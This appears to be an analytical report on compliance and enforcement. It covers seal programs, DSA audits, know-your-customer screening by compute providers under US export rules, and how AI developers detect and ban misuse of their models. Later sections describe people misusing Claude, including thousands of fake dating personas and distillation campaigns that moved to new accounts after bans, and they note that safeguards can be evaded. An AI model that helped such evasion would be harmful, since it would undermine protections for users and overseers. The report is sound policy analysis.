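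A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's checks did little to keep dishonest sites out, and those sites probably had more to gain from a seal than a shop that customers already trusted. TRUSTe also earned a fee for each seal it granted and nothing for a refusal. The share of untrustworthy sites among all TRUSTe members rose from zero in January 1998 to 3.4% eight years later. Visitors may have been slow to notice the decline because the first members were reputable.

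TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true even if the sites that passed were worse than average. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe didn't promise, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe's record on complaints was poor. It had received 3,416 since January 2003 and hadn't required any site to make changes as a result.

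A rival seal program, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That looks much better, though with so few sites the difference could be chance. BBBOnLine was slow to process applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped taking new applicants. When certification is voluntary, websites can choose the easier certifier.

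### Advisers who vouch for compliance

Companies also pay law firms and accountants to design their compliance programs, test them and investigate when they fail. American prosecutors and courts are more lenient with companies that have relied on such experts. Arlen and Kraakman's composite rule would also make an expert's approval valuable, because a company that could show it had monitored properly would pay a smaller fine.

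Eckstein and Shapira explain why managers and the expert advising them may both prefer that the expert not look too closely. Managers whose pay depends on the current share price may not want an adviser to stop a profitable violation, and they certainly don't want an investigation to blame them for it. Ideally, they would hire an adviser whom prosecutors consider strict but clients know to be accommodating. The adviser wants to keep the client. When something goes wrong, the managers can say they relied on expert advice, which the experts can say was based on what the managers told them.

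Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker, hired outside auditors to check its hygiene. An executive told the board that the audits had gone well, and the directors asked little more. Listeria in the company's products then killed several people. A shareholder lawsuit against the directors ended in a $60 million settlement, but the auditors faced no consequences.

A company could sue an adviser who did poor work, but its managers rarely want to, because the adviser knows what they did and could reveal it in court. Shareholders have more reason to sue but usually can't get the documents needed to prove bad faith. Eckstein and Shapira propose giving shareholders better access to these documents. They also propose that prosecutors give a company credit for hiring an adviser only if the adviser faces a real threat of liability, or at least public scrutiny.

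They concede that they can't measure how often advisers misbehave, because their evidence comes from companies that ended up in scandals and leaves out advisers who quietly prevented one.

### Europe's yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo and pay for a yearly independent audit (Google, 2025). The audits cover duties such as handling complaints about illegal content and reducing risks to children. The services choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial, but their audit reports are public. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026).

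Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors often accepted a platform's own definition of its duties. The Act says platforms must suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as at least seven violations in a year and set the first suspension at 24 hours. Its auditor, EY, had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on what the law means.

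Auditors also did little testing. EY reported that it had inspected a submission to Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and seen that the sender got a receipt. Under an earlier German law, by contrast, testers sent platforms many notices to see how they responded.

EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions that applied to Facebook, on the grounds that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act, which requires auditors to assess compliance. The practice also leaves gaps in the audit where the regulator already suspects a problem.

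The social network X had a more critical auditor, FTI Consulting, which gave its opinion even on matters under investigation. It found that X hadn't properly assessed the risks its service creates. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. The new terms in Gujarat wouldn't have allowed a plant to replace its auditor this way.

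KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, reports that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second rounds, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. We can't tell which from the opinions alone, but repeating a sample of the auditors' tests, as was done in Gujarat, would help.

Some auditors do criticize their clients. In the latest reports, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing they would push people toward less safe sites. The audit gives the Commission evidence to act on, but Pornhub has apparently been willing to accept a bad report.

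### Which tool finds which mistake?

Regulators can also check a firm's enforcement themselves. The table compares the main tools, most of which are better at finding one kind of mistake than the other.

| Tool | Failure it mainly reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners, officials who work inside the firm | Under-enforcement | They may grow too close to the firm, or their agency may not act on what they find |
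| Test customers | Under-enforcement if they pose as violators, over-enforcement if they pose as lawful customers | The firm may recognize them |
| Re-review of a random sample of decisions | Over-enforcement if the sample comes from refusals, under-enforcement if it comes from approvals | Missed violations may be too rare to show up |
| Published error rates | Whichever mistake the firm counts, usually over-enforcement | The firm does the counting |
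| User appeals | Over-enforcement | Many people with a good case never appeal |
| Yearly audits | Either in principle, but often only gaps in procedures | The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor |

Resident examiners can see what no outsider can, such as a budget that never grows or a staffing request that managers rejected. They are less likely to notice over-enforcement if their job is to look for missed crimes. Finding a problem also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed, as TD Bank's eleven years of warnings showed.

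Test customers and sampling aren't interchangeable when violations are rare. The invented firm in the screening example refused 80 violators and almost 2,000 innocent people. It accepted the other 20 violators along with about 97,900 innocent people.

If a regulator re-examines 500 of the refusals, it will find about 480 innocent customers, so the over-enforcement is obvious. If it re-examines 500 of the approvals, it has about a 90% chance of finding no violators. It would have to review roughly 24,500 approvals to find five. But if it sends in 100 test customers who pose as violators, about 20 will get through, showing that the firm misses around a fifth of violators.

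The regulator could also sample more heavily from customers who only just passed the check. That would find more violators per file, but it would miss those who never looked suspicious. Similarly, test customers reveal only how the firm treats the kind of violator they imitate. A bank's response to a crudely forged passport reveals little about how it would handle Carl, whose passport is real. Because lying to a bank can be a crime, a government that wants outside researchers to run realistic tests would need to authorize them.

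Published figures cost a regulator less, but they are only as reliable as the firm's definitions. YouTube's low dispute rate, for example, could hide many false claims. The Digital Services Act at least makes the largest platforms report on content moderation in a common format. The first such reports were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). A common format makes platforms easier to compare, but someone still has to re-examine a sample of decisions to check the figures.

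User appeals can expose wrongful refusals but not wrongful acceptances, because a money launderer won't appeal against a bank's decision to accept him. Better forms or faster replies can't fix this. A regulator that relied on appeals would push firms to be lenient, while one that looked only for missed violations would push them to refuse anyone doubtful. A bank supervisor who samples accounts the bank kept open should therefore also sample accounts it closed, whether or not the customers complained.

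## Can compute providers screen their customers?

Compute providers charge for each chip by the hour, so they can work out very accurately how much computing each customer has bought. Since 2021 the United States has tried several times to require providers to use that knowledge to screen customers. The early attempts achieved little, and the main rule now in force took effect only on November 19, 2026.

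### What a provider can see

Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, for 60 days. The provider has the company's name, a contract, a source of payment and a technical order specifying how to connect the chips. It will bill the company for 7.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can do roughly 990 trillion calculations a second, and a large job might achieve 40% of that. The provider can therefore estimate the total at about 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) without opening any of the customer's files.

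A compute provider can often tell training an AI model from everyday use of one. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks while they constantly exchange results. The chips behind a chatbot work in small groups on separate requests, and they get busier when users are awake. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably recognize large jobs of both kinds, mostly with data they already collect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, is harder to classify because it mixes the two patterns.

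Heim and colleagues concluded that a compute provider can't check what data a customer trains on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code or data. The provider also can't tell which model is running, so it can close an account but can't block one dangerous model. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's code or data. A provider may therefore know that a customer is training a very large model, but not whether it is a chatbot or a hacking tool.

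### An idea from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed an idea that Microsoft and several researchers had already raised. At the time, American cloud companies could rent out advanced chips without verifying who the customer was. Export controls stopped a Chinese company from buying the chips but not from using them over the internet.

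Under the proposal, a provider would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners. It would ask in general terms what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would then monitor the account and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding or a request for far more computing than the leading models need.

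These checks would apply only to customers whose total computation exceeds a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which by one estimate had cost $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of projects. It would have missed small specialized models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they left those models to other safeguards.

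They also argued that rented computing is easier to control than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while the US government can't get a chip back once it reaches China. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and proposed a narrower limit on companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organizations.

A year later Heim and colleagues set out four roles for compute providers. The table gives their view of what was feasible in 2024.

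| Role | What the provider does | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on who used how much computing | Yes, and providers already do much of it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and what kind of work they run | Probably for identity and for the type and size of large jobs, but not for code or data |
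| Enforcer | Restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules | Yes for whole accounts, not yet for individual models |

A provider has commercial reasons to do the first two jobs, since customers want security and the provider needs records to bill them. The conflict of interest starts with verification, when the provider has to question a customer who may be worth tens of millions of dollars to it.

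A different problem arises when a provider is its own customer. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centers. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use, but the company would then have to enforce them against itself.

### Early attempts in Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing over the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia therefore needed no license to let a Beijing company use a chip remotely, even if an exporter needed one to ship the same chip to Beijing.

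In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The main worry was hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined the two duties. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover American customers who used computing on the same scale, since an AI system developed in the United States can be dangerous too.

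The Biden administration hadn't finalized the rule when it left office in January 2025, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. Biden's officials had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in their last weeks. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule.

Customer checks returned in a narrower form in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security became more willing to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and to list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

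The same rule checks chips more strictly than customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The customer checks rest more on what the exporter and the buyer say. The exporter must confirm that military users and other prohibited parties won't get remote access. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that the buyer complies, but it may do so through the buyer itself if necessary. BIS promises to confirm the relevant parts of what exporters certify, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but no independent party has to test whether the buyer turns away prohibited users.

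That month the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In November the administration acted through its own regulation.

### The November 2026 rule

Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule applies wherever the data center is and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), covers even American chips inside foreign-made equipment.

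"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100, that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of a more powerful chip.

Several provisions are meant to stop companies from getting around the limit:

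- **Linked data centers count as one.** Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single system.
- **A change of use counts.** A data center that had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips needs a license before it gives such customers access above the limit, even if it wasn't a party to the original export.
- **Existing arrangements get 90 days.** Data centers that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions".

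According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products or videos to each user. This presumably spares large Chinese retailers and social networks that serve customers abroad. But a provider that can't read its customer's code can't easily confirm that 2,000 chips are recommending videos rather than training a language model. Usage patterns may offer clues, but the exemption still seems to depend a good deal on what the customer tells the provider.

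Exporters also now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to enforce these rules, although its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote them.

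Egan and Heim's limit would have counted the total computation a customer used, while the rule's limit counts the capacity available to a customer at once. The customer in the example, with 5,000 H100s for 60 days, is far above the rule's limit. A customer with 750 H100s is below it but could do as many calculations in 400 days. The rule therefore slows a Chinese developer down, which may be valuable when AI is advancing quickly, but it doesn't cap how much computation the developer can eventually do.

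### What counts as knowing?

A firm that is liable only for what it knows can protect itself by not asking. American export law partly addresses this by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and by letting the authorities infer knowledge when someone willfully avoids the facts. A chip seller that ignores a data center's plans to serve a Shanghai company would therefore be taking a serious risk.

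The standard is weaker when there are no warning signs. A seller that doesn't ask a data center about its future tenants may never learn anything that should make it suspicious. If it asks and gets a vague answer, it creates a record that prosecutors could use. Arlen and Kraakman described the same difficulty with companies that monitor their employees. The seller's easiest safe option may be a standard form in which the data center promises to have no large Chinese customers, much as Facebook's developers ticked a box to accept its terms.

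Hamdani's remedy was to combine a knowledge standard with a separate duty to monitor, and the government seems to want this too. The rule's text, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), requires data centers and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them. But the license requirement depends on knowledge. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether BIS penalizes firms for poor checks alone, or only when it can also prove that they knew about a forbidden customer.

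Banks' early experience suggests that firms will wait to see whether regulators enforce a rule before complying with it. Egan and Heim note that regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports.

BIS can cut off a data center's supply of new chips, which should worry the data center more than a modest fine. Without new chips, it will fall behind its competitors within a few years. Like the cap on TD Bank's assets, this penalty limits future growth.

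### Splitting the order

Public thresholds encourage people to stay just below them. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to do this by splitting up their computing, much as bank customers split up large cash deposits.

The provision on linked data centers blocks the simplest way to evade the limit, which is to spread the work over several sites of one provider. It is less effective against a customer who uses several providers. A Chinese developer that wants 3,000 H100s could rent 750 from each of four unrelated companies. Each would supply about 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit, and none would see the total. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to detect this, but warned that American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

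Splitting chips among four separate clusters makes them much less useful for training a large system. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such training required chips in one place, because the chips exchange so much data. Separate clusters work nearly as well as a single one for answering users' questions or running many small experiments, which are easy to divide. Developers have also been learning to train across distant sites, so this obstacle to splitting will probably shrink.

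### Stand-ins and middlemen

Compute providers face the same problem that Carl posed for the furniture importer's bank. A data center in Malaysia may have a tenant registered in Singapore, whose Singaporean owner secretly holds the shares for a company in Shanghai. Egan and Heim expected providers to check customers against government registers, but a register wouldn't show that he holds the shares for someone else. The shell-company experiments showed how easy such structures are to buy.

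Middlemen make screening harder. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so the company can't avoid it by renting through someone else. But the data center has to find out that its tenant is subletting, and the tenant may have promised its own customers confidentiality.

Even so, a compute provider has advantages a bank lacks. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 760 H100s cost about $20 million a year. A customer of that size negotiates a contract and talks to the provider's engineers about how to set up the cluster. A shell company with no staff can fill in a form, but it would struggle to explain what it wants to do with 5,000 chips. The provider can also visit the customer's offices and ask who is funding the company.

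The provider also sees activity after a customer signs up. Egan and Heim list logins from a country of concern, and large data transfers to or from one, as possible warning signs. Customers can disguise where they connect from, but keeping that up through months of daily work by a large team is harder than deceiving a bank once with a nominee's passport.

There are also far fewer providers to supervise than banks. Egan and Heim thought their scheme would affect only a few, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, all with large compliance departments. The November rule reaches well beyond these to neoclouds, smaller companies around the world that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out. Neoclouds have fewer compliance staff, and some get a large part of their business from Chinese customers.

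These advantages are still mostly theoretical. Nobody appears to have tested compute providers the way Findley and colleagues tested banks and company sellers. Such a test would be harder to run, because an invented customer can't plausibly order $20 million of computing by email. But researchers could at least find out what providers ask of customers who want a few dozen chips.

### Nvidia asks for customer lists

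The rule gives chip suppliers a reason to police data centers. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information summarized in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement.

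Nvidia had started to set limits shortly before the rule appeared. In early November it told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Faisal describes the limit as half of a company's capacity rather than its revenue. Either way, it was far looser than the rule that followed. Under the capacity version, a data center with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the government's limit.

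Nvidia can make such demands because its chips are scarce. A company that sells to a data center would normally be reluctant to question its customer, for the same reasons as a bank. But when demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can refuse one buyer and sell the same chips to another, so it loses little money by enforcing the rules. If chips become plentiful, refusing a buyer will mean losing the sale, and Nvidia will have more reason to accept a doubtful list.

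The lists also serve Nvidia's own business. A list of who rents how much would help any supplier decide which clients to favor, and Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule, which has nothing to do with China. A neocloud might reasonably worry that Nvidia will use the list to court its customers. Each neocloud also writes its own list, so a dishonest neocloud can leave a customer out.

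Some distributors told neoclouds they wouldn't supply Nvidia chips to those that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Faisal. This goes further than the law requires, since the rule permits such rentals up to the limit without a license. It looks like de-risking, probably for the same reason as at banks. A distributor gains little from a neocloud's small Chinese accounts but could get into trouble if they grow.

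### Megaspeed

Suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips, show how much the seller's own incentives matter. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing the chips to China, according to Stan. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China.

These are suspicions, and the reports don't establish how many chips reached China or what Nvidia knew. But the case shows why checking a buyer's identity may not be enough. Megaspeed was a real company in a country open to American chips, so confirming its name and address would have revealed little about who would use the chips or whether they would stay where Megaspeed said they were.

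A seller also has the most reason to go easy on a customer worth billions, as the screening formula predicts. Personal ties can add to the problem. Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and that he returned within weeks. The arrangement was weak whether or not the relationship affected any sale. Faisal writes that Huang has always treated chip allocation as a personal decision, so the person with the final say over a buyer was also responsible for the company's sales.

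### Cost, privacy and lost business

The industry's first objection is cost, and the experience of banks gives it some support. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They reply that a compute scheme would affect very few customers. A thorough $50,000 investigation would add only 0.25% to the cost of a $20 million account.

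This reply works better for their proposal than for the November rule. The rule's limit appears to apply to all of a data center's Chinese customers together, so forty tenants with 20 H100s each would exceed it with a total of 800. A provider can safely skip checks on small customers only if all the unchecked accounts at its linked sites together stay below about 760 H100s. A large provider will quickly exceed that total, and may have to ask every business customer where its parent company is based.

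Privacy is more delicate, because cloud companies promise customers that nobody will look at their data. Egan and Heim accept that a rule breaking this promise would provoke a strong reaction, and they designed their scheme to use only identity documents, billing records and the technical details of the order. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the GDPR protect individuals much more than companies, and that nearly all customers on this scale are companies.

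That answers the fear that providers will read customers' code, but a company may also want to keep secret how much computing it buys. A competitor that learns of a sudden order for 20,000 chips can infer that a new model is coming. A confidential report to the government carries some risk of a leak, and sharing the figures among rival providers, or with Nvidia, carries more.

The objection that screening loses business involves the most money. One headline quotes a complaint that Nvidia's 51% requirement "will definitely hurt business". According to Faisal, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a ban on Chinese cloud customers would cost American companies market share and encourage China to build its own industry.

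Part of this loss is intended, because a rule that keeps computing away from Chinese developers will inevitably reduce their suppliers' sales. Providers may also lose less than the totals if they can rent the chips to someone else. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, bought for data centers with Chinese tenants, came up for resale after the announcement. The price of renting one had fallen by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. If the rule caused the whole drop, a provider that replaces a Chinese tenant at the new price gives up only about 7% of its revenue from those chips. It would lose much more if the chips stood idle while it looked for a new tenant.

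Competition from other countries is less of a threat to the November rule than it was to earlier proposals. Heim and colleagues worried that customers would move to places with laxer rules. Because the November rule applies to American chips anywhere in the world, a Chinese developer gains nothing by moving from a data center in Malaysia to one in Brazil. If it turns to Chinese-made or smuggled chips instead, the United States loses the advantage that Egan and Heim saw in renting, since no provider subject to American law can see how much computing the developer uses or cut it off.

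## How well do AI developers police misuse of their own models?

A compute provider usually can't see what its customers do with the chips they rent. An AI developer that runs its own model for customers can see much more, because every request passes through its systems. Developers use this access for misuse enforcement, which means detecting, blocking, banning or reporting users who break their usage rules. Developers mostly wrote these rules themselves, and they are also the source of nearly everything outsiders know about how well the rules are enforced.

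### From a flagged request to a ban

Suppose a user asks an AI model to look for weaknesses in a company's network. The developer's rules forbid help with hacking, and a classifier (a program trained to recognize forbidden requests) flags the request. The user could be a criminal or a consultant the company hired to test its defenses, and both might type the same words.

The mildest responses affect only the request. The model can refuse, or the developer can hand the request to a weaker model that would be less useful in an attack. If an account keeps setting off the classifier, staff may review its activity and then warn, suspend or ban the user. In serious cases, according to *Threat Intelligence* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigators also try to work out who is behind the activity, and the company uses what they learn to improve its filters.

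Violations are rare, so even a good classifier mostly flags innocent requests. Suppose one request in 50,000 breaks the rules, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags one in 1,000 innocent requests. Out of 10 million requests, it flags 180 violations and about 10,000 innocent requests. If the developer banned everyone behind a flagged request, it would lose about 55 honest customers for each dishonest one. A refusal harms an honest customer much less than a ban does, so it makes sense to refuse on weak evidence and ban only on strong evidence.

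Some requests are hard to judge however good the classifier is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude to study toxins that could lead to new painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's biology filter let most of this work through by design, because blocking it would also have blocked useful medical research. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through vetted access, where it checks who a customer is before relaxing the filters. This resembles a know-your-customer check, and a malicious researcher employed by a respectable laboratory could probably pass it.

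Handing a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, but easier to hide. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic said it would tell users when it refused or downgraded a request over national security concerns, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hamdani had recommended the same kind of notice for web hosts that remove material. A chemist who doesn't know a weaker model wrote her answer can't object, and may rely on a worse answer than she thinks she paid for.

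### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The latest count (Anthropic 2026) is almost eight times the previous one. The table starts with Anthropic's (2025) figures for late 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
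| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The eightfold rise in bans doesn't mean that eight times as many people misused Claude, because one operator can open thousands of accounts and the count may also cover more kinds of offense than it used to. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban (Anthropic 2025). By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and of its policy on which countries it serves (Anthropic 2026). The totals don't separate these reasons, so we can't tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to anyone dangerous.

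The rate of wrongful bans is missing too. The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of the bans, which would be the error rate if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. The true number is probably closer to 42,000, because someone who loses a thousand fake accounts has much less reason to appeal than an honest customer. But Anthropic also decides the appeals, so even the lower figure depends on how carefully it reviews its own decisions. Appeals succeeded about three times as often in early 2026 as in late 2025, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became more willing to admit them.

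*离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Chinese-language discussion of Anthropic's bans on Claude accounts surged in October 2026. It accuses Anthropic of being willing to ban any number of innocent users rather than miss one offender. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a programmer there breaks its rules just by logging in. The rules justify banning that programmer, but the ban resembles de-risking because it is based on the user's country rather than their conduct. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

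### The misuse nobody found

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports about some of the people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams and covert influence campaigns, including a Chinese operation. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from the previous nine months in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biology.

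In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on over 20 dating apps. These personas chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks, and the users had been told that everyone on the apps was human. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A classifier that judged one exchange at a time would have had little to flag.

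Cases like this show what misuse can look like, but not how common it is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. A developer could fill a report with impressive cases whether it catches nearly all serious offenders or very few.

A developer that studies the accounts it has banned learns only about the offenders it caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. It had found those accounts through its automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the updated classifiers should be better at finding people who resemble past offenders but may still miss the kinds of offender that Anthropic has never caught.

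A random sample at least partly avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week broke the company's rules on elections. That is at most about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. To find 100 violations at that rate, Anthropic would have to examine 5 million conversations, which only software could do. The estimate also leaves out violations that nobody could recognize from one conversation, like the dating fraud.

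A new detection tool can show how much older ones missed. In early 2025, Anthropic looked for child sexual abuse images by comparing uploads with images already known to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, 2,018 of its 15,079 reports of such material came from a classifier that recognizes previously unknown images, which the older method would have missed. For most other kinds of misuse, nobody has published even a rough comparison like this.

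### When a ban protects the developer

Anthropic has strong reasons of its own to stop rivals from distilling Claude, which means training their models on its answers. Companies commonly and lawfully distill their own models, but a rival that secretly collects millions of Claude's answers can copy some of Claude's abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and then compete with Anthropic.

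Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing this. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak it used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic has responded with special classifiers, identity checks on suspicious accounts and changes to what Claude reveals of its reasoning.

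These bans may also protect the public. Anthropic says a copied model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, so somebody could use it for things Claude would refuse. We can't separate the two motives using the report, but it does show that a strong motive isn't enough. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic was protecting its most valuable asset and still failed to prevent 151 million exchanges, though it may have left some accounts open for a while to find out who was behind them. Developers are unlikely to do better against misuse that doesn't harm them.

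Other bans cost the developer money. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules produced an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

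This figure is more credible than most in this field, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. It is still hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) makes clear that it covers customers Anthropic had identified as violators, so it leaves out the ones Anthropic missed. But many of the customers it counts may have done nothing worse than use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't allow it. It would help to know how long Anthropic kept serving these customers after identifying them, and whether it was slower to cut off the large ones, as Facebook was with developers that bought a lot of advertising.

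### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic also limited sales of one model before any misuse occurred. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company decided that Mythos 5, a model without the usual safeguards, posed too great a cyber risk for public release. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations can apply for access to the current Mythos model.

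As the newsletter observes, if people can easily get around its safeguards, Fable may be about as dangerous as the model Anthropic held back. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

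In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", he wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause doesn't affect models already on sale. Since Anthropic hasn't published the standard, outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell or what would justify ending the pause.

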